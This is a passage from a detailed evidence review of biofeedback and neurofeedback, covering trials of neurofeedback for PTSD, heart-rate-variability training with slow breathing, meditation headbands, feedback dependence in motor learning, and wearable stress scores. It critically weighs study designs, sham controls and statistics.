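At three months, 12 of the 20 patients on real feedback no longer met the criteria for PTSD, compared with six of the 18 on sham. The paper's discussion describes this difference as significant, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about .12. The sham patients were also seven years older on average and had scored higher for dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings), so the sham group may, by chance, have included patients who were harder to treat.

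The evidence on alpha has the same weakness. During sessions, alpha was significantly lower with real feedback than with sham only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test gives a p-value of about .07 for the overall difference. Resting alpha rose significantly in the real group and not in the sham group, but again the two groups' changes did not differ significantly. Patients whose alpha rose more did not recover measurably more.

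The drop in severity was almost twice as large with real feedback. That difference would matter to patients if it were real, but 38 people are too few to establish whether it was, so the results do not show that the training failed. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not register the trial in advance and that the groups did not differ significantly. They suspect that the control patients improved because they too spent 20 minutes a week sitting calmly and built a relationship with trauma-informed clinicians.

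#### The wider evidence on trauma

Berman, Cowansage and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms*, reviewed nine randomized trials of neurofeedback for adults with PTSD. They could calculate an effect for eight, which they grouped by type of control. The effects below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour neurofeedback.

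| Comparison | Trials | Extra improvement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG training against waiting lists, usual care or no treatment | 5 | 1.32 | 0.66 to 1.99 |
| EEG training against sham | 1 | 0.43 | −0.23 to 1.09 |
| Brain-scanner training against sham | 2 | 0.05 | −0.54 to 0.63 |

The first row includes the trial by van der Kolk, Hodgdon and colleagues (2016), *A Randomized Controlled Study of Neurofeedback for Chronic PTSD*, which assigned 52 people to either neurofeedback or a waiting list. The smaller effects in sham-controlled trials suggest that hope and attention explain much of the benefit in waiting-list trials, although the two kinds of trial also had different patients.

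The second row includes only the alpha-lowering trial, because no other sham-controlled trial of EEG training met the meta-analysis's criteria. The meta-analysis therefore can't confirm that trial's result. Berman and colleagues rate their certainty as low for the second row and very low for the other two.

They also found that longer courses of EEG training had larger effects. They count this in neurofeedback's favour, just as a drug is more likely to be causing an improvement if higher doses work better. But none of the five trials behind this finding had a sham control, and longer courses also give patients more time with a therapist and more reason to expect results.

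*Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback and its effect* (Voigt, Mosier and Tendler, 2024), an earlier and more favourable review, combined trials with and without sham controls and reported a large benefit with high certainty. Berman and colleagues question how it calculated the effects and point to a significant conflict of interest, as Voigt works for a medical-device consultancy.

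### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that the three trials' results may not differ much. HIRREM's advantage over sham was about 0.37 standard deviations and the alpha trial's was 0.43, both with wide margins of error. The Salzburg trial found no advantage, but it could easily have missed one of 0.2 or 0.3. The results would fit a small specific effect in all three trials, but they would also fit no specific effect at all if chance slightly favored HIRREM.

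If the difference is real, the first possible explanation to examine is the shams. In Salzburg, sham patients had a real task, a needle that responded to their brain activity, and a chance to succeed. HIRREM's random tones were unrelated to the listener's brain activity and may have been less soothing than tones that followed a relaxing brain. The technologists also knew who was getting the random tones. The trial with the least lifelike sham found the clearest benefit, which is suspicious.

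HIRREM may also work better because it requires no learning. The Salzburg patients could strengthen a rhythm only while they were trying to, and a treatment that acts on a passive listener might not have that limit. Without results for brain activity, this is a guess.

The choice of outcome explains less of the difference between the HIRREM and Salzburg results than it might seem to. HIRREM succeeded on self-report and the Salzburg team used a sleep laboratory, but Salzburg patients' own ratings also showed no advantage for real feedback.

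A good repeat of the HIRREM trial would play the control group another participant's tones, so that both groups heard the same kind of sound. Software would assign the tones, and the technologists would not know who received which. A team with no ties to the company would record participants' sleep as well as ask them about it. The trial would need about 115 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point advantage. At the original size, it would have only about a 50% chance. If tones linked to the listener's own brain activity still worked better, that link would probably matter. If the replayed tones worked just as well, a good recording could replace the sensors.

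The alpha trial needs to be repeated with more patients, about 85 per group, and with the direct comparison between groups registered in advance as the main outcome. A third group could meet the same clinicians and sit quietly for 20 minutes a week without feedback. If that group recovered as well as the other two, clinics could offer the visits without the electrodes.

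## Heart rate variability scores and slow breathing

The heart measures in the HIRREM trial were hard to interpret partly because slower breathing can raise heart rate variability (HRV). Biofeedback trainers use this effect deliberately by telling people to breathe about six times a minute. Researchers can test the parts of HRV biofeedback separately by giving people this instruction without the score, or by changing only the breathing pace. This is harder with neurofeedback because trainees often can't say how they change their brain waves.

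### Variability and coherence

The HRV measure in the first section's example is called the root mean square of successive differences, or RMSSD. For a recording with N intervals, where I₁ is the first interval in milliseconds and I₂ the second,

$$\text{RMSSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left(I_{i+1}-I_i\right)^2}.$$

If the intervals between heartbeats are 800, 850, 900 and 850 ms, the changes from one to the next are 50, 50 and −50 ms. Each change squares to 2,500, so the average is also 2,500, and its square root, the RMSSD, is 50 ms. If the intervals are 840, 850, 860 and 850 ms, the changes are 10, 10 and −10 ms, and the RMSSD is 10 ms. Both sets of intervals average 850 ms, or about 71 beats a minute, but the first has five times the variability of the second.

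Another common measure, SDNN, is the standard deviation of all the intervals. It doesn't depend on their order, so a slow drift in heart rate over several minutes raises SDNN much more than RMSSD. According to Topol's *The Big Holes in Wearable Heart Rate Variability And Readiness Scores* (2026), Apple has relied on SDNN while nearly all other wearable makers use RMSSD, so two devices can report quite different "HRV" for the same night.

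A coherence score measures how regular the variation is. Software splits the changes in heart rate into waves of different speeds, finds the strongest wave, and compares its power with the power of everything else. Nashiro, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing coordination and responsivity of emotion-related brain regions*, give the formula that the HeartMath company's emWave program uses:

$$\text{coherence} = \frac{P_{\text{peak}}}{P_{\text{total}}-P_{\text{peak}}}.$$

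If the strongest wave has half the total power, the score is 1. At 80% it is 4, and at 90% it is 9. Because the score is a ratio, the size of the swings cancels out, so a person with small, smooth waves can score higher than someone with large, ragged ones. A steady heart rhythm therefore raises the coherence score, and the easiest way to produce one is to breathe slowly and steadily.

### Why six breaths a minute

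The rise and fall of heart rate with each breath is called respiratory sinus arrhythmia. Blood pressure produces a second rhythm through the baroreflex, which Tosti, Corrado and colleagues (2024) describe in *Integrated use of biofeedback and neurofeedback techniques in treating pathological conditions*. When pressure rises, sensors in the blood vessels send a signal that slows the heart, which brings the pressure down. When pressure falls, the heart speeds up.

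This correction takes several seconds, so it tends to overshoot, and heart rate naturally tends to rise and fall about once every ten seconds. Most people breathe 12 to 20 times a minute, which is too fast to reinforce that rhythm. When someone takes one breath every ten seconds, each breath reinforces the rhythm at the right moment, and heart rate rises and falls by much more. The best pace differs slightly between people, so trainers often test several, from about 4.5 to 6.5 breaths a minute.

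*Psychophysiological effects of slow-paced breathing at six cycles per minute* (Laborde, Allen and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect in 112 healthy young adults. Each person breathed in time with a ball on a screen in two five-minute sessions. In one session, a phone also showed their live heart rate, and they corrected their breathing if its waves looked uneven.

| Before, during and after | With heart-rate display | Without display |
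|---|---|---|
| RMSSD (ms) | 47, 91, 48 | 46, 90, 47 |
| Pleasantness (1 to 9) | 6.2, 5.8, 6.4 | 6.2, 5.6, 6.1 |
| Arousal (1 to 9) | 3.5, 2.5, 3.1 | 3.4, 2.2, 3.2 |
| Stress (0 to 10) | 6.7, 5.7, 6.2 | 6.5, 6.1, 6.4 |

RMSSD almost doubled within five minutes and returned to its starting level in the five minutes after. People felt calmer and somewhat less stressed while breathing slowly, but found it slightly less pleasant than sitting still.

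### Gaming the score, or taking the treatment

Bose, who has used a biofeedback game that rewards slow breathing, points out that a player can score high while mentally planning a shopping list. The sensor measures heart rhythm, which follows the breath whatever the person is thinking or feeling. If the score is meant to measure calm, pacing the breath games it, much as tensing the forehead gamed the beta score.

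Supporters of HRV biofeedback can accept all of this and still argue that slow breathing is the treatment and the score only teaches people to do it properly. Like a pill, slow breathing might work regardless of what the person is thinking about. *Heart rate variability biofeedback* identifies exercise of the baroreflex as the best-supported mechanism, which would strengthen the body's control of blood pressure. Another proposal is that the large swings in heart rate affect the brain through the vagus nerve and strengthen the networks that regulate emotion. There is no comparable theory for forehead tension.

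If slow breathing is the treatment, people who do it should improve more than people who spend the same time on an equally convincing exercise that doesn't affect heart rhythm. The display should matter only if it helps them breathe better. If slow breathing is just a way to game the score, it will raise the score without improving people any more than the other exercise does.

### Slow breathing with and without the display

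In Laborde and colleagues' experiment, the display added almost nothing to RMSSD. People rated their feelings as slightly more pleasant overall in the session with the display, but none of the changes over time differed significantly between the sessions. Everyone had practised with the display beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether beginners need it. But it suggests that people who already know how to breathe slowly can do without it.

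Laborde and colleagues also describe a 2012 experiment with 44 trained musicians who were about to do a task meant to make them anxious. One group first did half an hour of slow breathing with feedback, another did the same without feedback, and a third had neither the breathing nor the feedback. HRV and anxiety improved about equally in the two breathing groups. Two longer trials, of 10 and 15 sessions, found better HRV with feedback, but the feedback groups also trained at their own best breathing pace and saw several kinds of display, so the heart-rate display may not have caused the difference.

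One comparison does favor the display. In that study by Bockeler and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating the Role of Breathing Guidance on Game-Based Interventions for Relaxation Training*, a commercial biofeedback game raised slow heart-rate waves more than paced breathing did, and people found the game less stressful than following a pacer. Some people may prefer a game to a pacer, which could matter over months of practice.

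### Slow breathing against ordinary breathing

The best test of slow breathing itself used no sensor. In *Effect of coherent breathing on mental health and wellbeing*, Fincham, Strauss and Cavanagh (2023) randomly assigned 400 British adults to breathe at about 5.5 or 12 breaths a minute for ten minutes a day over four weeks. Both audio guides had the same instructor, background sound, and advice on posture and muscle relaxation. Participants knew the technique only as "rhythmic breathing", and the two groups were equally confident in it after their first session.

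On a stress scale from 0 to 42, the slow breathers' score fell from 15.7 to 12.7 and the others' from 15.6 to 12.6. A month later the scores were 12.1 and 12.7, and did not differ significantly. Anxiety, depression and wellbeing also improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

This trial found no advantage for slow breathing, and it was large enough that an advantage of more than about 0.2 standard deviations is unlikely, by a rough calculation from the scores after training. But the researchers couldn't check how fast participants breathed at home, and they did not measure HRV. The participants came from the general population, and most were not severely stressed. Because the trial had no untreated group, it also can't separate the benefit of sitting down to breathe every day from ordinary change over time.

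*The Impact of Resonance Frequency Breathing on Measures of Heart Rate Variability* (Steffen, Austin and colleagues, 2017), a smaller laboratory study, found that pace does matter, at least briefly. People breathed for 15 minutes at their own best pace, breathed one breath a minute faster, or sat quietly. Those at their best pace reported a more positive mood than either of the other groups. A lasting effect from one breath a minute would be surprising, since the difference between 5.5 and 12 breaths a minute had none over four weeks. A meta-analysis that Laborde and colleagues cite also found no extra benefit from a personal pace over a standard six breaths a minute.

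### Training people to keep the heart steady

Nashiro, Mara Mather and their colleagues at the University of Southern California compared training that raised heart-rate swings with training meant to reduce them. They randomized 121 healthy adults aged 18 to 35, of whom 106 finished. For five weeks, participants practised at home with an ear sensor for 20 minutes a day, rising to 40.

One group breathed at their best slow pace and tried to raise their coherence score. The other group tried to keep their heart rate low and steady by, for example, imagining the ocean or listening to music. Their software displayed a "calmness" score, which was 10 minus the coherence score. The researchers worried that people in this second group might discover that physical activity reduces HRV and move about to earn points, so they also told them to lower their heart rate. The researchers told both groups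 that their training might improve their emotional wellbeing, and both could earn money for beating their own scores.

The slow-breathing group had much larger heart-rate swings during practice. But negative mood and depression scores improved in both groups, by amounts that did not differ significantly, and anxiety did not change in either. With 106 people, the trial would usually detect a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations but could miss a smaller one. The participants were also healthy, so their scores had little room to improve.

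The researchers had planned for the calmness group to reduce their heart-rate swings below resting levels. That did not happen, so the trial compared large swings with roughly normal ones. It was still a good test of whether large swings improve mood, and it found no sign that they do. Both groups felt better, which could have been because they rested quietly for half an hour a day or because they expected to benefit.

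The brain scans gave slow breathing some support. The main outcome, a change in the connection between the right amygdala and a region at the front of the brain, did not differ between the groups. But the connection on the left strengthened more with slow breathing (p = .02), as did connections within several emotion-related networks. *Modulating heart rate oscillation affects plasma amyloid beta and tau levels* reports that the training also affected blood levels of two proteins linked to Alzheimer's disease in 108 younger and older participants. So the swings in heart rate may well affect the body, but these measures are also proxies, and people's ratings of their own emotions did not show a matching change.

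#### The people whose HRV rose

*Changes in Negative Emotions Across Five Weeks of HRV Biofeedback Intervention* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) added 59 older adults and examined HRV at rest, without paced breathing. Changes in resting RMSSD over the five weeks did not differ significantly between the two kinds of training. With both groups combined, people whose resting RMSSD rose more tended to become less anxious (correlation −0.19).

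The paper's title calls the emotional changes "mediated" by changes in HRV, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. The two changes also happened over the same weeks, so becoming less anxious might have raised people's HRV. The correlation was stronger in the slow-breathing group (−0.27) than in the calmness group (−0.10), but chance could easily have produced that gap.

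### Sham feedback and the meta-analyses

Sham-controlled trials of HRV biofeedback are rare, and a convincing sham is hard to build. People can feel themselves breathe, so they may notice when the wave on the screen doesn't follow their breathing. If the sham includes a slow pacer, the control group also gets the supposed treatment. *Novel Methodological Tools for Behavioral Interventions* proposes a sham for future trials. *Heart rate variability biofeedback for critical illness polyneuropathy* (Sedghi, Bartels and colleagues, 2024) reports a sham-controlled trial, but in patients with nerve damage after critical illness, a condition very different from everyday stress.

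Most of the favourable evidence therefore comes from trials with weaker controls. *Efficacy and Methodology of Remote Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback Interventions* (Vann-Adibe, Tsui and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 studies in which people practised at least partly at home, and included only those that compared biofeedback with a waiting list, usual care or no treatment.

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
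|---|---|---|
| HRV (SDNN) | 0.44 higher | 0.17 to 0.72 |
| Depression | 0.41 lower | 0.05 to 0.77 |
| Stress | Not significant | |
| Anxiety | Not significant | |

The depression result rested on ten studies, and leaving out any one of four of them made it non-significant. In the biofeedback groups, 17% of people dropped out, compared with 8% in the control groups. This could make the treatment look more effective than it was if the people who left were the ones who weren't improving. Longer practice was not associated with a larger fall in depression.

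Earlier reviews were more positive. According to Vann-Adibe and colleagues, a 2017 meta-analysis found a large effect on anxiety, and Pizzoli, Marzorati and colleagues (2021), *A meta-analysis on heart rate variability biofeedback and depressive symptoms*, found a medium effect on depression across 14 studies. Nashiro and colleagues note that most earlier studies compared biofeedback with no intervention. In such comparisons, the measured effect includes the effects of hope and daily rest, as it did in the waiting-list trials of neurofeedback for trauma.

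A study of students shows how much the comparison with a control group matters. In *Physiological adaptation during heart rate variability biofeedback in young adults*, Panayotova and Velikova (2026) followed 47 students for about three months. Stress, anxiety and depression fell by 1.3 to 1.9 standard deviations in the biofeedback group, which would be a very large effect for any treatment. By the end, the differences between the two groups had narrowed, although more of the biofeedback group than of the control group had improved by at least 20%.

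For healthy people who want less stress, the evidence favours a regular quiet practice over any particular heart rhythm. If they try to raise their score, the increase is probably proxy gaming, though the practice may still help them. For people with depression, the question is still open because the trials that found a benefit did not compare slow breathing with another convincing exercise. Slow breathing is easy to keep up without the device, since a clock is enough to time six breaths a minute.

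### Why a higher HRV need not mean better health

Factors other than breathing also affect HRV. Standing up, alcohol, fever and hard exercise usually lower RMSSD. Laborde and colleagues asked their volunteers to avoid alcohol and strenuous exercise for 24 hours, and food and drink for two hours, then recorded everyone in the same sitting position. Many of the readiness scores on watches and rings are based partly on HRV, but these devices can't control what their wearers do before a reading.

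Age matters even more. Before training, typical resting RMSSD in the California trial was about 56 ms among people aged 18 to 35 and 34 ms among those aged 55 to 80. HRV was a poor guide to mood. Older adults with higher RMSSD had somewhat better moods (RMSSD and mood disturbance had a correlation of −0.33), but RMSSD and mood were essentially unrelated among the younger adults.

Topol reviews studies in which people with low HRV were more likely to die early, particularly of heart disease, but finds "no hard evidence" that raising it improves health. Illness can produce the association by itself, since a failing heart may both lower HRV and shorten life. A breathing exercise can raise HRV without repairing the heart. If a 70-year-old with an RMSSD of 34 ms doubled it by breathing slowly, as Laborde's young volunteers nearly did, the reading would be higher than a typical 25-year-old's, but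 five minutes later it would probably be back to 34 ms.

People can also get better while their HRV stays the same. *Resting State Heart Rate Variability in Depression* describes 50 hospital patients who had about nine weeks of intensive psychotherapy. Their depression eased, but their RMSSD did not change significantly. About two thirds were taking antidepressants. Psychiatric drugs can lower HRV, so they may have hidden a rise. A program that evaluated the therapy by RMSSD alone would have recommended stopping it.

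## Meditation headbands and practice without them

In slow-breathing training, a clock can replace the heart sensor because people know what the sensor rewards. Someone wearing a Muse headband hears the app play calm weather or a storm and has to guess what caused the change. People also do most of their meditating without equipment, so the best evidence that a headband teaches meditation would come from sessions in which people don't wear it.

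### How the software decides that someone is calm

Muse's dry electrodes need no conductive gel, so the headband is quick to put on, but the signal is poorer. *Consumer-Grade Neurofeedback With Mindfulness Meditation* (Treves, Bajwa and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system turns that signal into sound. A short calibration before the meditation gives the software a baseline for the wearer. The headband amplifies and filters the signal and sends it to a phone or other device, where software tries to remove eye and muscle activity, classifies what remains and picks the sound. The algorithm is private, but Treves and colleagues think it probably rewards alpha and theta waves and may use other bands too.

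The choice of baseline can change the score a lot. Early versions of Muse calibrated with a word-association task, while Muse 2 uses a short body scan, a meditation in which people move their attention from one part of the body to the next. Suppose the rewarded signal is 4 units during the word task, 7 during the body scan and 8 during meditation. The same meditation would then score as a doubling relative to the word task but only a 14% rise relative to the body scan. Similarly, Paskewitz and Orne's students seemed to learn alpha control because a dim lamp had lowered their starting point. The headband studies did not report their calibration systematically, so readers can't tell how much it affected the scores.

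If the guess about alpha and theta is right, the calm score is weak evidence of calm. Orne and Paskewitz's volunteers maintained their alpha while they waited for electric shocks. High theta at rest is associated with drowsiness, so the headband might also score a wearer who is nodding off as calm.

### What the headband trials found

Treves and colleagues combined 16 randomized trials, with 763 participants, and five smaller studies in which people meditated both with and without feedback. Most of the studies used the Muse headband. In 11 of the 16 trials, the control group meditated with an app or audio tracks, so the results mostly show what a headband adds to meditation.

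Many trials measured an outcome but did not report the numbers, sometimes with only a note that the result was not significant. Treves and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each missing result set to zero. The effects below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour the headband.

| Outcome | Available numbers only | With zeros for missing results |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in distress | 0.29 | 0.16 (p = .03) |
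| Cognitive tests | 0.31 | 0.07 (p = .48) |
| Physiological health | 0.25 | 0.11 (p = .57) |
| Mindfulness | 0.08 | 0.02 (p = .83) |
| The device's own brain score | −0.01 | No results missing |

Only the reduction in distress remains after the correction. An effect of 0.16 standard deviations would leave the average headband user less distressed than about 56% of the control group, compared with 50% if the headband added nothing. The true effect could be nearer 0.29, since the correction treats missing results as zero and some may have been slightly positive. But the apparent benefit for cognition was just as large before the correction and disappeared after it.

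None of the 21 studies used sham feedback. The headband group got a brain sensor, while the control group usually got an app, which is less exciting. Treves and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the small benefit is "neurosuggestion", a placebo effect from people's faith in neuroscience and technology. Grosselin and colleagues' trial of a different headset supports this, since relaxation and anxiety improved about as much with sham feedback as with real feedback. The trials in the meta-analysis were also small, typically with 30 to 50 people, and one Italian research group ran seven of the 16.

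Users' brain scores rose during training, but only in an analysis that left out the control groups. The three trials that compared the scores with a control group's found no difference, though with 165 people in total they could have missed a gain of up to about 0.36 standard deviations. In Maaz and colleagues' experiments, alpha likewise rose in everyone who sat and looked at the circle. Failure to learn is common in neurofeedback generally. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationships between real-time neurofeedback training parameters* (Galang, Velásquez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 55 groups of healthy adults and linked success to the recording device, the complexity of the feedback, the EEG band and whether people rehearsed first.

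The headband trials don't show proxy gaming, because feedback did not raise the score. Users felt slightly better without any sign that they had changed their brain waves, which is consistent with a placebo effect.

A small placebo-driven benefit may still be worth the $100 to $200 a headband costs, particularly to someone who would not otherwise meditate. But buyers know little about the risks, because only two of the 21 studies assessed adverse effects (they found none), and no study in the set lasted longer than eight weeks. Treves and colleagues cite a 90-day study without a control group in which 71% of participants wanted to keep using Muse. That is weak evidence of a benefit, because the control group was the most satisfied in Paluch's study of students.

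### Bose's case against rewarding calm

Bose argues that better sensors would not solve the problem, because the mistake is to reward a body signal at all. Bose expects such devices to fail in three ways. The first is proxy mismatch, where the score also rises in states that are not the goal, such as drowsiness or mild dissociation. The second is strategy shortcutting, or proxy gaming, where the wearer learns to enter one of those states or to hold the jaw in a way that changes the signal. The third is transfer failure, or skill dependence, where the wearer is calm with the device on but no calmer than before with it off.

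Bose worries most about the shortcut of emotional suppression. Someone who suppresses their feelings may have a quieter EEG and weaker skin responses than someone who allows themselves to feel them, so a device that rewards those signals would reward suppression as readily as calm. Bose cites research on intensive meditation in which people mistook suppression for equanimity and later suffered for it. If a headband encouraged suppression, most of the 21 studies would not have detected it.

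The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper with no new data, and Bose is careless in places. Bose describes ADHD neurofeedback as raising the ratio of theta to beta, when the standard training lowers that ratio. Bose also cites Ros and colleagues' 2020 article as evidence that this training improves attention, but the article is a checklist for designing and reporting studies. Finally, Bose writes that every current device in this class has the flaw. These devices may well all reward a proxy, but there is no sign in the headband trials that users learned to exploit it.

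### A cue for distraction

Bose proposes four rules for a better device:

1. Target one thing that the sensors can measure, which for meditation is the moment when the mind starts to wander.
2. Play a neutral cue when this happens, and never reward a good state. This rules out pleasant sounds, scores and badges.
3. Trigger the cue from half-second stretches of EEG alone. Heart rate and breathing lag by several seconds, so a cue based on them would come too late.
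4. Judge the device by how well people meditate without it.

According to Bose, no current product follows all four, though a prototype would need only about $450 of parts.

Detecting a wandering mind may be harder than Bose suggests. Treves and colleagues point out that EEG signals don't correspond closely to attention, and that even whole-brain scans show quite different patterns of mind-wandering in different people. Bose's solution is to train the software on each wearer for two weeks, with prompts at random moments that ask whether the mind is settled, wandering or unclear. But Bose concedes that beginners often mislabel subtle states. If a wearer reports pleasant drowsiness as "settled", the headband will not alert them when they doze.

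Bose claims that cueing only distraction prevents shortcuts, because it leaves no reward to take a shortcut towards. However, silence can be a reward. People who buy a meditation device want to meditate well, and they will soon take the cue as a sign that they have failed. Let N be the number of times the mind wanders in a session and d the share of those lapses that the software detects. Ignoring false alarms, the expected number of cues is

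$$C = N \times d.$$

Learning to meditate reduces the number of times the mind wanders, but a wearer can also get fewer cues by making those lapses harder to detect. Suppose the mind wanders 20 times and the software detects 70% of the lapses, which gives 14 cues. If practice halves the wandering, the cues fall to seven. They also fall to seven if the mind still wanders 20 times but a tense forehead cuts detection to 35%. The device would record the same progress in both cases.

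The warning tone in Orne and Paskewitz's shock experiment was a cue of this kind, and the students could keep it from sounding without being calm.

Bose's rule probably makes gaming less tempting, since there is no score to beat. It also addresses another concern of Treves and colleagues, that continuous sound may draw attention away from the breath, because the wearer would hear almost nothing in a good session.

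#### Taking the headband away

The fourth rule is a better safeguard, because a trick that fools the software doesn't help once the software is removed. In Bose's transfer test, people first meditate for two weeks with sensors but no cues. They then train with cues for six weeks, except for one cue-free session a week, and then meditate for two weeks without the headband. The device passes if people notice sooner that their minds have wandered in the last two weeks than in the first two.

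Like any test of transfer, this one needs a control group, which could hear cues copied from another person's sessions.

The measurement also needs improving. In the last two weeks, app prompts are the only source of data. If people report whether their mind is wandering at that moment, their answers can show how much of a session they spend wandering, but not how long each lapse lasts. For example, ten lapses of 30 seconds and 20 lapses of 15 seconds both take up a quarter of a 20-minute session. It would be simpler to give the same prompts before and after training and compare how often people answer "wandering".

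None of the headband trials that Treves and colleagues describe was a test of this kind. Their mindfulness result comes closest, because some of the questionnaires ask about everyday life, when people aren't wearing the headband. Headband users scored about the same as the controls, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 standard deviations either way. The headband therefore seems to add little to what people learn from an app, but there is also no sign that training with it leaves people much worse off when they aren't wearing it.

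### When feedback gets in the way of learning

Researchers who study how people learn movements have worried about dependence on feedback for decades. In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed what became known as the guidance hypothesis. *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, by Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, summarizes it as the idea that feedback helps when learners use it to reduce errors and does harm when they rely on it. Constant feedback makes practice go well because people always know what to correct. But they may never learn what a correct movement feels like, and then they can't tell what to correct when the feedback stops. *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, by Schmidt and Shapiro, reports experiments that fit the hypothesis, in which people who got less feedback did worse in training but better on a later test without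 any.

Meditation may be especially prone to this problem, because noticing that the mind has wandered is a large part of the skill. A wearer who returns to the breath when the app plays storm sounds is practising the return, but not how to notice a wandering mind without the app.

#### Good practice, poor learning

Akizuki, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of self-control of feedback timing on motor learning*, had 42 young adults squeeze a cylinder with a force of 100 grams, then 400, then 250, for ten seconds each. One group saw their force and the target on a screen as they squeezed. Another saw both only after each attempt, and a third chose between the two options for each attempt. Everyone practised 12 times and came back a week later to do the task without feedback.

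| Feedback during practice | Average error a week later | Frustration in practice (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 11.0 | 10 |
| After each attempt | 6.7 | 43 |
| Own choice | 5.2 | 36 |

The live group made the smallest errors in practice and felt the least frustrated, but did worst a week later. A company that judged the three methods by practice scores or by how pleasant they were to use would have wrongly chosen the live one.

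The people who saw their results afterwards had also practised without a live display, as the test required. Some of their advantage may therefore come from having practised under the test conditions. This hardly matters to someone with a headband, who will also lose the live feedback when they take it off.

People given the choice used live feedback in 61% of attempts at first and 29% by the end. In a second experiment, with 34 people, those who chose had an average error of 4.9 a week later, compared with 8.6 for those who received the same schedules without choosing. A headband app could easily offer the same choice by letting users turn the sounds off.

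*Congruent sonification during practice impairs cue-reduced recall* (Sasaki, Niijima and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drawback with sound, which Muse uses. The researchers taught 40 adults a sequence of 15 hand positions in virtual reality. Half also heard a tone whose pitch depended on their hand's position. By the end of practice, both groups hit about 80% of the targets. When the researchers removed the targets and the tones, people who had trained without tones hit 82%, while those who had trained with them hit 68%. Both groups could draw the sequence almost perfectly, so the tone group knew where to move but had trouble doing it in time.

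The tests took place in the same session as the practice, so they can't show what people would remember a week later. The tone group had also heard a preview of the correct sequence, which may have contributed to the difference. *Divergent effects of pitch feedback on online and offline motor sequence learning* reports a milder result, in which people who trained with matching tones lost their advantage without the sound but did no worse than the others.

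#### When more feedback helps

The guidance hypothesis is less well supported than these experiments suggest. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) list several studies that failed to confirm it, including the first experiment in a 1990 paper by Winstein and Schmidt, two of its main proponents. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning*, found no significant effect, during or after training, of giving feedback less often, and judged the studies severely underpowered.

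*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* covers 37 studies with 1,145 people. People who got less frequent feedback did better by 0.06 standard deviations soon after practice and by 0.21 on a delayed test. This increase fits the hypothesis, but chance could easily explain it (p = .47). Both analyses compare how often people got feedback, so they don't directly test live feedback against feedback given afterwards.

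For complex skills, more feedback can be better. *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning* (Wulf, Shea and Matschiner, 1998) found this for slalom movements on a ski simulator, and *More Feedback Is Better than Less* (Fujii, Lulic and Chen, 2016) found it for an unfamiliar arm movement guided by sound. In some cases, an intermediate amount may be best. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, a balance study, people who got feedback 67% of the time improved and kept the gain, while those who got it 0%, 33% or 100% of the time did not.

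Live sound might therefore help beginners recognize a settled mind, but later hold them back if the sound never fades. This is a guess, since gripping a cylinder and skiing are very different from meditation.

### Gains that last for months

The skill learned through ADHD neurofeedback does not appear to depend on continued use of the device. *Sustained effects of neurofeedback in ADHD* (Van Doren, Arns and colleagues, 2018) pooled ten randomized trials with 506 children and adolescents and examined their symptoms two to 12 months after training. The table shows how much inattention had improved since the start, in standard deviations.

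| Group | End of training | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Neurofeedback | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Controls without an established treatment | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Controls with medication or self-management training | 1.08 | 1.06 |

The neurofeedback groups had stopped training by then, so the benefit lasted without the device. Van Doren and colleagues also take this as support for a specific effect of neurofeedback. They argue that a placebo effect may last but is unlikely to keep growing, and that the improvement in control groups that received no established treatment was no longer significant at follow-up.

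Neither argument is convincing. The further improvement after neurofeedback ended was not significant. The controls' improvement did not fade: it was 0.28 and then 0.29, and it lost significance only because the second estimate was less precise. In the Collaborative Group's later trial, children who had sham feedback were still much better almost two years after treatment, so a lasting gain doesn't require feedback from the child's own brain.

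Van Doren and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a placebo effect. Only 11 of the 250 controls had sham feedback. Parents provided nearly all the ratings, and in most of the trials they knew which treatment their child had received. Their hopes may therefore have made the ratings more favorable at follow-up too. Any improvement due to regression to the mean would also last. The children were also getting older, and some parents may have learned better ways to handle homework.

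The choice of data may make the benefit look more durable than it was. Most of the trials analysed only children who completed the follow-up. In one trial, more than half of the neurofeedback group had started medication by six months, so Van Doren and colleagues used the two-month results instead. This reasonably kept the effect of the drugs out of the figures, but it also left out a sign that neurofeedback had not been enough for those children.

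If the feedback itself had a lasting effect, people who trained with real feedback would still differ months later from people who trained with sham feedback. Testing this for headbands would require some people to train with weather sounds generated from another wearer's signal. Someone who is still calmer six months after they stop using a headband may have learned to meditate, which an app might have taught them just as well.

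## Stress, sleep and readiness scores on watches and rings

Watches and rings take readings day and night, unlike meditation headbands, which give feedback only during a session. Most wearers never try to control the signal. They see a score in the morning and use it to decide whether to go for a run or worry about how they slept. The score may not reflect their actual state, and seeing it may also change that state.

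### How a pulse becomes a score

Most of these devices shine light into the skin and detect each pulse from the light that comes back. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* describes how the watchmaker Garmin gets a stress score from this signal. Every three minutes, software from the Finnish company Firstbeat turns heart rate variability (HRV) into a number from 0 to 100. The watch gives no score when it detects physical activity, so that a run doesn't count as stress. Posture and time of day can still affect the result. Garmin treats scores up to 25 as rest and scores above 75 as high stress, but it does not publish enough of the formula for others to reproduce it.

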